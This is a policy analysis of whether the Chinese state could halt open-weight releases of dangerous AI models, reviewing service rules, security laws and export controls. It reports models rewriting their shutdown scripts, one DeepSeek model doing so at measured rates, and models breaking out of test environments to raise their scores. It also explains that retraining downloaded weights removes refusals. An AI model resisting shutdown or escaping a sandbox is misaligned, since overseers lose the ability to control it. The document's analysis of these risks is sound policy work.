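# Whether the Chinese state would halt the open-weight release of a dangerous AI model

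## What would it take to halt an open-weight release?

Several of the most capable AI models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. These companies post their trained models online, and people around the world copy them, run them on their own machines and modify them. If a model turns out to be useful to criminals or weapon-makers, nobody can take the copies back. Whether the Chinese government would stop such a release depends on its motives and on what it knows. Timing also matters a great deal, because an order to withhold a model may achieve very little if it arrives even a couple of days after people have started downloading it.

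### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, whatever the licence. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, an issue brief on China's open-weight developers, places such releases on a scale that starts with models nobody outside the developer can use. Many people reserve the term "open source" for the other end of the scale, where the training data and code are also public, but few developers go that far.

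Chinese companies and newspapers use "open source" more loosely, so a headline with the phrase may not be about weights. On 2 December 2026, DeepSeek "open-sourced" the software that runs its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but this did not put a new model into circulation. 崔 (2026) explained in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？*, written for the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, that weights carry the ability a model gained in training, while this kind of software determines how well computing power turns that ability into a service.

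The alternative to a download is hosted access, where users send requests through the developer's website, app or API (a channel for requests from other programs) and get answers but never receive the weights. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and switch the model off. It can also choose who uses the model, which it can no longer do once it has published the weights. When the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, in April 2026, it restricted access to a select group of American organisations (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*).

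A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up its filters. Many of the safeguards on a hosted model are in separate software on the developer's servers, which screens requests and answers. The downloaded file doesn't include that software. Training can teach a model to refuse certain requests, and that behavior is part of the weights, but someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

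Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, found that one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). An official who tries the model only through the company's website may see a rate closer to 12%, and would underrate the risk of releasing the weights, because anyone who downloads them gets the model without those guardrails. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 requires tests of open-weight candidates without the service's safeguards, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

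### Dangerous models, and what counts as a halt

A dangerous model here means one that would give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, or that could escape human control. A company, a Chinese ministry and a foreign government may each judge differently what counts as serious help.

A halt is an act of the state that prevents, delays or limits the publication of weights, by formal order or private instruction. A company's own decision to keep its weights closed is not a halt, though the two can look the same from outside. In August 2026 Alibaba launched its flagship model Qwen3.8-Max and promised to release the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights closed, a departure from earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max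 without open weights*). Commercial motives would explain the change, but so would a private instruction from an official, and the decision would count as a halt only in the second case.

On 4 December Alibaba did publish one model of the new generation, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has about one-seventieth of the flagship's parameters. If officials chose to limit a release rather than forbid it, the result might look much like this.

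States also restrict technology for reasons unrelated to accidents or misuse, chiefly to keep it from rivals. One order can serve both aims, and the official who gives it need not say which he has in mind. But the two aims can require different remedies. Removing a model's hacking skills addresses the safety objection but not the strategic one, because rivals would still get its other capabilities. Keeping a model off foreign sites while it circulates freely inside China makes sense for a government worried about rivals, but much less sense for one worried about attacks on Chinese networks.

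China's Ministry of Commerce issued draft export controls on AI technology in October 2026, but the motive is unclear. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) relays the view that the draft may have more to do with deals like the sale of the Chinese start-up Manus to Western companies than with frontier models.

### The developers and the authorities

DeepSeek first drew worldwide attention to Chinese open weights with its reasoning model of January 2025. It published its latest model, V4.1-Flash-1017, in October 2026 under the permissive MIT licence. Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the American site Hugging Face in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, offers *GLM-5.3* for download there under its own licence, and offers the newer GLM-5.4 as a hosted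 service. Alibaba's newest open release is a small Qwen4 model, released on 4 December, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) described as meant for local deployment and coding.

Xiaomi and MiniMax also belong on the list. Xiaomi, the phone maker, publishes the MiMo series, and in October Brand and Lambert found that its V2.6-Pro topped one independent ranking of open models. Shanghai-based MiniMax said in August that it planned to open-source a new model, and it launched another flagship, M4, in early December.

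On the state's side, responsibility is spread over several bodies:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and public AI services, and doubles as the office of a Communist Party commission.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs technology export controls together with the Ministry of Science and Technology, which also steers public research.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises telecommunications, electronics and software companies.
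- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning authority, guides large investments, computing centres among them, and houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service.
- The Party leadership under Xi Jinping stands above all of these and can overrule any of them, in public or in private.

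### Where the state can step in

Graham Webster, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He concludes from this that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since all three were released. It is plausible that Beijing could stop a release at any time before the weights are uploaded. His conclusion about risk is less certain, because officials who had never examined the models would also have let them through.

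An official could first intervene during training, by telling a developer to leave out certain data, add safety training or stop. Unlike a filter, any change made at this stage becomes part of the weights and so of every copy.

Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some idea of how much filtering training data can reduce a dangerous skill. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts therefore removed about nine and a half points of a 57-point gain. This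 put the model below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model that scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so Moonshot could fairly say that it had not extended what open models can do. But most of the skill remained, which would have disappointed a government that wanted it gone.

Alibaba made a similar cut in Qwen4-Max. It dropped data meant to boost attack skills and kept data for defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws, according to Stan. But attackers also need to find flaws, so the data it kept could help them too. An official who intervenes this early also has to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do, because there is no model to test yet.

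Once the developer has trained and tested a model, the evidence of its dangers is about as good as it will get before release, and the weights are still on machines the company controls. The state can forbid publication outright, require more training, or allow only hosted access. It can also delay the release, which has some value against cyberattacks because software makers can use the time to fix the flaws the model can find.

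Chinese developers often open hosted access first and upload the weights later, which leaves a further interval before the weights are public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on 23 October that the model was available in the company's apps and API that day and the full weights would follow by 4 November. Z.ai has moved more slowly with GLM-5.4. It opened the model to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November, with the API to follow after a safety assessment and the weights to come in "a responsible manner" at no stated date, according to the business outlet Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). The API opened on 2 December, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026).

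When a company lets the public use a model before releasing its weights, many outsiders can test it, including foreign governments. If they find something alarming, the state can still stop the release, and it knows the date by which it must act. Moonshot allowed twelve days, which is little time for a ministry that must consult other ministries but enough for an official to telephone the company. These companies leave such an interval by habit, however, and one in a hurry could skip it.

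Uploading the weights is an ordinary file transfer. An employee with a copy of the weights and the password to the company's account can start it from China or from a server abroad, and it takes hours at most for all but the largest models. To halt a release at this stage, officials must reach a handful of people before the upload finishes. An order to the company will probably work if the company is willing to obey, but it will not stop a thief or an employee who has decided to publish anyway.

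Once a model has been uploaded, the state's ability to halt its release depends largely on where the files are hosted. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B simultaneously on ModelScope, which it runs in China, and on Hugging Face, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost (钛媒体, *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B*). Chinese officials can order ModelScope to take a page down and expect it to comply, but they have no such authority over Hugging Face. They could block Hugging Face inside China, which would not stop downloads elsewhere, or order the Chinese developer to delete the files from its own account there. Deletion would remove the official copy worldwide, but not the copies other people had already made.

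### A withdrawal that came too late

In April 2024, Microsoft withdrew a language model within hours of its release because the developers had skipped a required safety step, although nobody had found the model dangerous. A China-based team at Microsoft Research Asia, one of the company's laboratories, had made the model, WizardLM-2, by further training an open model from the French company Mistral AI. Microsoft required approval from its internal Deployment Safety Board, which tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content. The team had published WizardLM-2 without that approval, according to a report in The Information relayed by Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. In an apology that Android Authority reproduced, the researchers wrote that they had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing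 because they were unfamiliar with the new release process.

Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours after releasing it, but several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to both sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet.

When the withdrawal came, OctoAI, which sold access to open models, had already put WizardLM-2 online under the label "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", according to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. A search for the original name would have missed that copy. Ten days after the apology, the GitHub user ethanc8 posted a public list of surviving copies, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (2024). The user asked for more copies and warned that he or she had not checked the listed ones against the originals.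 Deleting the official page had left the model available and made it harder to tell a faithful copy from an altered one.

The Chinese government would be in a worse position than Microsoft was. Microsoft owned the model, controlled the accounts and acted the same day, without having to persuade a foreign company or a reluctant developer. A state would first have to notice the release, then agree internally that it was dangerous, and then reach the developer.

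The best reason to doubt the comparison with WizardLM-2 is that Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger, with nearly three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its file would be about three terabytes, which few people can easily store. Webster points out that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. But a connection of one gigabit per second could download the file in under seven hours. The model's size would limit how many people could use a copy far more than it would delay those who could, including hosting companies, well-funded laboratories and foreign governments.

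A late order can still end the developer's hosted service, cut off corrections and support, discourage cautious businesses from adopting the model, and keep the next version from coming out. But blocking the next version is less useful if outsiders can build something similar from weights already released. By Moonshot AI's account, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training, and K3's weights were already public. The rise from 33.3% to 81% on the company's exploitation test therefore came from further work on a model that anyone could download. Few outsiders have the computing power and skill to repeat that work, but an order against K3.1 Pro would not have stopped those who do from trying. A government that waits for a model to prove dangerous may find that it needed to withhold the previous version's weights.

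## Do China's AI service rules and security reviews cover the release of weights?

Since August 2023, companies in China have needed official clearance before they open a chatbot to the public. No domestic rule in force in early December 2026 requires the same clearance before a company publishes weights, though export law can apply under separate conditions. Several security laws are broad enough to cover weights if an official chose to invoke them, but the official would first have to know about the model.

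### Rules written for services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that uses generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content. It exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. A company that only posts weights for download doesn't generate content for the public, since the people who download them run the model on their own machines. The natural reading is therefore that an open-weight release on its own falls outside the Measures.

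The drafting history supports this reading. The draft applied to anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the Chinese public, directly or indirectly. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes that the final text dropped "develops" and kept only those who serve the public directly. The change removed indirect providers, and a developer whose weights power somebody else's chatbot is a fairly clear example of one.

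Article 22 offers limited support for a wider reading. Its definition of providers includes those who offer services through programmable interfaces "and other means", and a regulator could argue that a download page is one of those means. If the page also lets visitors try the model, the trial is hosted access, which the rules cover without that argument. Otherwise, the regulator would have to argue that providing a file is a service.

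The penalties in the Interim Measures would also be of little use against a release. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings, criticise the company publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service, but suspension would not affect weights that people have already downloaded. Article 19 would be more useful to a worried official, because it requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical assistance. A developer with a public chatbot in China therefore has a legal duty to answer questions about the model behind it, whatever the developer plans to do with the weights.

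Later rules have kept the same kind of trigger. According to a University of Cologne blog, a 2026 rule on companion chatbots requires a security assessment when a provider launches a service, makes major technical changes, or passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The registered-user threshold can't be applied to a model on a download site, because the model has no registered users.

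### How a filing works

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. In practice, this covers chatbots open to the general public. The CAC has added a separate, more demanding filing for generative AI to the older algorithm filing. The company that runs the service submits this filing, even if another company trained the model. According to a guide by Tech Jack Solutions, a company that only connects its app to a model that already has a filing can use a simpler registration, which the CAC's provincial office handles alone.

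The applicant begins by testing itself. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in 2024 by China's standards committee for cybersecurity, told applicants to carry out a safety assessment and submit the report. A fuller national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It sets out the work in some detail:

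1. The company compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, plus 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. The last group must include China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so that a model cannot pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.
3. It checks its training data. In a manual sample of at least 4,000 items, 96% must be free of the listed problems. In a larger sample that software checks, the figure is 98%.
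4. It tests the model's answers, at least 90% of which must contain none of the 31 risks.

To pass under the 2024 requirements, a model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The company then sends the provincial CAC office an application form, its self-assessment, the keyword list, the test questions and its rules for labelling data. The provincial office reviews the application first, then the national CAC does. Tech Jack Solutions estimates in a commercial guide that the whole process takes three to six months, which is probably a rough figure.

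The national standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it in filings, so applicants have good reason to follow it. The introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

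### What the tests look for

Eight of the 31 risks in the standard concern "socialist core values". These risks include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine others concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The standard sets a minimum of 50 test questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others.

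The list has no entry for cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, or a model that escapes human control. A tester could put a question about malware or nerve agents under terrorism, national security or the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit. But the standard sets no minimum number of such questions, and the 90% pass mark applies to the sample as a whole. If weapons questions made up less than a tenth of the sample, a model could answer them all in full and still pass.

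The 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements* came closer to addressing dangerous models. They told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. However, they set no test or pass mark for these risks.

Even with questions about weapons added, the filing would measure how a model answers, not what it can do after someone retrains it. A model with expert knowledge of software flaws would therefore do well if it consistently refused harmful requests.

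The filing does affect published weights indirectly. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's output before any other processing, so a company cannot reach 90% just by filtering answers on its server. It has to train the model to give acceptable answers, and the effects of that training stay in the weights if the company later publishes the same version. This fits Webster's observation that Chinese models come with some political discipline built into the weights. China could in principle do the same for hacking or biology by adding those subjects to the test, though retraining could undo the effect.

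The standard, which DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft, also has rules for models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. The user must activate the service through an official channel, and the device must have a keyword filter and receive security updates when it is online. But these rules depend on the provider staying in contact with the device, which a developer that publishes weights does not do.

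The standard calls for another in-house safety assessment after an important update. Companies must also report changes to their algorithm filings, but a full review lasting three to six months would be hard to repeat for each version at the speed Chinese developers work. Either companies apply long before a model is finished or, more likely, officials do not require the whole filing again for each version. If officials don't, even a hosted model may reach the public in a version they have not tested.

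### The chatbots that waited in 2023

The filing can keep a product from the public. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but limited it to invited users and business customers for more than five months. With official approval, Baidu opened it to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Zhipu, Baichuan and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public at about the same time.

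Some of the same companies had already released weights. Zhipu and Tsinghua University had published a small model, ChatGLM-6B, in March, and Baichuan had published one in June. Alibaba is the clearest case. It released the weights of Qwen-7B in early August, after the CAC had issued the Measures, but opened its chatbot to the general public only in mid-September. These models were weak by present standards, and officials may have thought them harmless. Still, the companies could release weights while their chatbots awaited approval, which is consistent with the text of Article 2.

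### Broader security and ethics powers

Outside the AI service rules, several Chinese laws give officials powers over technology, data and research. The laws differ in what triggers these powers and who decides whether to use them.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, ban on attack tools | Supplying a program made specifically for intrusion or data theft | Police, and courts in criminal cases | Fines and up to 15 days' detention; prison under the Criminal Law |
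| Cybersecurity review | Certain purchases, data handling and foreign listings, or an agency's belief that a product may affect national security | Cybersecurity Review Office, inside the CAC, with other agencies | Penalties under the Cybersecurity and Data Security Laws |
| Data security review | Data handling that may affect national security | State reviewers, whose decision is final | Fines of up to 10 million yuan and closure of the business for the gravest breaches of data rules |
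| National Security Law, Article 59 | Key technologies, IT products or major activities that may affect national security | Central government departments, each in its own field | None in the article itself |
| Science and technology ethics review | Research or development that carries ethical risk | The developer's own committee, with outside experts for listed activities | Correction orders and loss of public research funding |

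Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not create a licence for models or set a penalty for publishing them. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of network security to 10 million yuan, but a regulator would still have to identify a breach before imposing a fine.

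The ban on attack tools is older and is the part of the law most relevant to a model that can hack. It covers programs designed *specifically* for attacks, so a general-purpose model that can both write business software and break into a network would probably fall outside it. The Criminal Law also punishes people who supply a tool to someone they know is committing such a crime, but a developer that posts weights publicly does not know who will download them. A company that trained a model only for intrusion and published it would face much greater legal risk.

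Cybersecurity review usually begins when an operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power company, buys a product, or because of how a platform handles data. An agency can also ask for a review of a product or service, with approval from the Party's cyberspace commission. The product list in the rules includes servers, large databases and cloud computing, and ends with a general phrase for other products that matter to network or data security, which an official could apply to a powerful model. The first stage can take 45 working days and a contested case 90 more, longer than the twelve days Moonshot allowed before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But reviewers can demand precautions in the meantime, so they could ask a company to hold back the weights on the first day. They used this power in 2021 to stop the ride-hailing company Didi from registering new users.

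The Data Security Law of 2021 fits the publication of weights well. It defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, and data handling as including provision and disclosure. Weights are an electronic record, and uploading them discloses that record. Article 24 provides for a national security review of any data handling that may affect national security. Nothing in the definition of data excludes a model, although the drafters had customer records and maps in mind more than neural networks.

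A related rule might work even faster. Companies need the CAC's approval before they send "important data" abroad, and since 2024 they can assume that their data is not important unless an agency has notified them or publicly announced that it is. On this reading, if an agency declared a model's weights to be important data, the company would have to apply for approval before uploading them to an American site. The agency would need to know about the model in time to make the declaration.

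Article 59 of the National Security Law is even broader, since its term "key technologies" would easily cover a frontier model, but it sets out very little procedure. Ministries have used it as the basis for more detailed systems, including cybersecurity review and foreign investment screening. Neither requires a developer to report a planned release of weights.

Unlike the rules that apply only once there is a service or a transaction, ethics review covers research and development. Ten agencies issued trial rules that took effect in December 2023. Organisations working on AI must set up an ethics committee if their research touches sensitive areas, and outside experts must give a second opinion on certain listed activities. The list includes models able to mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. It does not include hacking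 or weapons expertise in a general-purpose model. In ordinary cases the company's own committee does the review, so the state may never learn of the project. Regulators added ethics review rules specifically for AI in 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

### Warnings that do not bind

Chinese regulators have described the dangers of open weights much more directly in guidance than in law. TC260, under the CAC's direction, has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first edition said that future AI might copy itself and seek power. Version 2.0 (September 2025) added that AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it did these things, and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of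 AI escaping human control* (2026).

Version 2.0 of the framework warned that defects in an open-source base model spread to the products built on it. It also listed more than 30 safety measures for different stages of a system's life, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. One of these measures, a way for developers to return to an earlier version, works only for a hosted service.

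TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that no one can repair every copy at once. It also criticises closed models for safety rules that outsiders cannot audit or adjust. A separate box describes models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The authorities therefore know, at least in general terms, why a release of dangerous weights would be hard to correct.

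None of the frameworks is law. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said that version 3.0 is not binding but that regulators could use it to judge companies. His interviewer said that the framework draws red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Such limits apply to the people who download or use a model. A company in China can obey them, but they would not restrain someone abroad who has no reason to follow Chinese guidance.

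The framework can still matter as a standard when a regulator has some other power over a company. If the CAC is already reviewing a developer's chatbot, its staff can ask how the developer has dealt with the dangers listed in the framework and put pressure on it if the answer is poor. A company with no chatbot in China would have less reason to worry about this.

### Weights without a Chinese service

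Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model with strong hacking skills, uploads the weights to Hugging Face and offers no app, API or other service to people in mainland China. The Interim Measures exempt the company. It has no service to file, so it does not have to run the 2,000 test questions or report the results. The ban on attack tools probably does not cover the model, because it can do many other things. If the work falls within the ethics rules, the company must consult its own committee, which can approve the project without telling a ministry.

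If a Chinese business later builds a public chatbot on those weights, the business has to deal with the CAC. That would be easier if the model already had a filing, so developers who want Chinese customers have a commercial reason to file. The Hangzhou company in this example does not want Chinese customers, and in any case the weights would already be public by the time a business applied.

The remaining powers, above all the Data Security Law and Article 59, are broad, but an official would have to choose to use them. Some would say they are enough because a Chinese company would be unlikely to contest an order citing national security. The company probably wouldn't contest it, since the decision in a data security review is final and a firm that needs the government's goodwill has little to gain from disputing whether weights count as data.

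But an order to stop a release requires an official who knows about the model and objects to it before the upload. Filing makes this easier for chatbots, because the company must come to the CAC and can't open the chatbot to the public until the CAC agrees. The vague clauses give the state ample authority to refuse a release of weights, but they don't require anyone to ask for permission, so the release goes ahead unless someone intervenes. This difference may not matter much if the model's dangers are obvious and the developer announces its plans weeks ahead, but it matters a great deal if a little-known company uploads a model without notice and its capabilities become clear a week later.

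Vague rules may also make companies cautious. A developer that is unsure what the law allows may call an official before a risky release, and the state would then learn about the model even without a formal duty to report. There is no public record of how often this happens. A developer in a hurry could instead conclude that it does not need to ask, since no rule mentions weights.

The service rules do not require a separate approval for publishing a model's weights, but DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 does. According to ChinaTechNews, the company now requires one internal approval to host a model and another to publish its weights. DeepSeek can change this policy or make an exception without breaking any of the rules described here.

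### Rules that might close the gap

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work towards a draft of a general AI law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). Three years later, a Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, AsiaOne reported, which suggests that the law is not nearly ready. Legal scholars have also written model laws, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was still covering new expert drafts in October 2026. These drafts may influence officials, but they have no legal force.

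Most of the official work in 2026 has dealt with particular uses of AI. In May, officials issued joint guidelines telling developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Developers can do this only on servers they control. China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes a draft standard that the authorities released in July for grading the security risks of AI applications. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reports that the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models the same month, covering data leaks and false answers. The benchmark could help officials judge a model before release if they extended it to hacking or weapons and required developers to test their models on it.

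*China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that officials were also considering a national security law against the theft of AI technology and had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss tighter access. Such a law would not necessarily stop a company from releasing its own weights, unless the drafters also treated certain models as national secrets.

The most relevant plan became public in November 2026. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that China is preparing safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment, partly in response to the risk that AI could escape human control. Planned legislation would also cover data, computing power and algorithms. Rules that begin at the development stage could require tests before a company publishes weights, whether or not it runs a chatbot in China.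 But the plan has no timetable, and officials could not punish a company for skipping the tests unless a law backed the standard.

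## Can export law stop Chinese companies from publishing weights?

Export law comes closer to covering an open-weight release than the AI service rules do, because it applies to sending technology abroad whether or not the company runs a chatbot in China. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed adding the largest AI models to its list of controlled technologies and told companies to register certain exports in the meantime. But the ministry also promised almost immediate approval for open-source releases, so it is unclear whether the new rules would stop one.

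### How China controls technology exports

The Foreign Trade Law divides technologies into three groups. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and can export the rest freely as long as they register the contract. MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology list the prohibited and restricted technologies in the export catalogue. MOFCOM's 2023 edition, *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录*, includes national security, the public interest, public morals and human health among the grounds for a prohibition. A model that helped people make biological weapons would fall under at least two of these grounds.

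As CSET points out, the catalogue does not explain how officials review applications to export a restricted technology, but other regulations set out two steps. The company first asks for a letter of intent, which officials have 30 working days to grant or refuse. It can begin serious negotiations with the foreign buyer only after receiving the letter. Once it has a contract, it applies for the export licence, which can take another 15 working days. Provincial commerce departments and science officials handle these applications together. The procedure suits a sale to a known buyer, but an open-weight release has no buyer and no negotiated contract.

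A company that exports a restricted technology without a licence faces a warning, confiscation of its gains and a fine of one to five times those gains. In serious cases prosecutors can bring charges such as smuggling or leaking state secrets. A developer that gives its weights away may have gained almost nothing from the release, so the fine might be trivial, and the developer would have much more reason to fear prosecution.

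The state also has export powers that don't depend on the catalogue. Since 2004 the Foreign Trade Law has allowed MOFCOM, with the State Council's approval, to temporarily restrict or ban an unlisted technology. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology with both civilian and military uses. If officials notify a company that its technology may endanger national security or help someone build weapons of mass destruction, the company must apply for a licence even if the technology is on no list. The law also covers Chinese citizens and companies that supply foreigners from outside China.

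So Beijing could probably have used export law to block the release of a dangerous model before October 2026. But these powers, like those in the Data Security Law, work only if an official knows about the model before the upload.

### Recommendation algorithms and the sale of TikTok

Beijing first made prominent use of the catalogue on AI in August 2020, when the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. MOFCOM added personalised recommendation technology, the kind of software that chooses the next video a user sees, to the restricted list. This software was much of what a buyer would be paying for. According to BestHub's *Will TikTok’s Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?*, ByteDance now needed formal permission to export it, and experts advised the company to consider pausing substantive negotiations. ByteDance said it would strictly comply with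 the law.

No buyer could now get the algorithm without MOFCOM's consent, though the ministry had not forbidden the sale. In the deal that closed in January 2026, ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm and licensed it to a new American venture.

The TikTok case shows that the ministry can change the catalogue in the middle of a transaction and that a large company will obey. But it is weaker evidence about open weights. The TikTok talks went on for months, and a buyer would have needed ByteDance's engineers to hand over a working system, whereas someone who downloads weights needs no further help from the developer. Beijing was also protecting a valuable technology from a forced sale, so the case doesn't show what it would do about a technology it thought dangerous.

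### The talks of July 2026

Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to the risk-intelligence company RANE (2026). The officials were also considering limits on funding for AI start-ups. The report came less than a month after the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models.

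Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM was leading the consultations and that regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about limiting overseas transfers, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reported that the talks also covered training data and chip designs.

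The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, which stressed that officials had decided nothing. The strictest option would have ended open-weight releases of flagship models, because a developer can't keep weights inside China once anyone there can download them. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* added that the curbs might apply to models not yet released.

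Officials had begun work on the draft in the first half of the year, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told the account that the technical criteria for AI had kept changing, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. A state media account has an interest in describing the process as harmonious, but the lawyers' description fits the outcome on open weights, where the ministry ended up close to the mildest option.

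### A draft list and a duty already in force

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026. Press reports often confused two measures with different legal effects.

The first measure is a draft in which 商务部 (2026) proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. The public could comment until 15 November. The list does not require any company to get an export licence until the ministries adopt a final version.

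No final catalogue appears to have come out by early December. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. A wait of several months would be normal. The ministries published a draft on battery technology in January 2025 and adopted it that July, and the revision before that took about a year. However, the 2023 catalogue took effect the day it was published, so companies may get no grace period this time.

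The second measure is export registration, which has been compulsory since 16 October. Before exporting a technology on the draft list, a company must register on a MOFCOM website if it intends to do any of the following:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling a patent
- license technology held in China for use abroad
- let a foreign party become the technology's owner or controller
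- make any other export for which MOFCOM has expressly required registration

The duty also covers exports that a company had begun but not completed by 16 October.

The notice does not mention publishing weights among these cases. The second case comes closest, since an open licence gives everyone, including people abroad, permission to use the model. If a company disputed that the second case applied, MOFCOM could use the fourth to require registration anyway.

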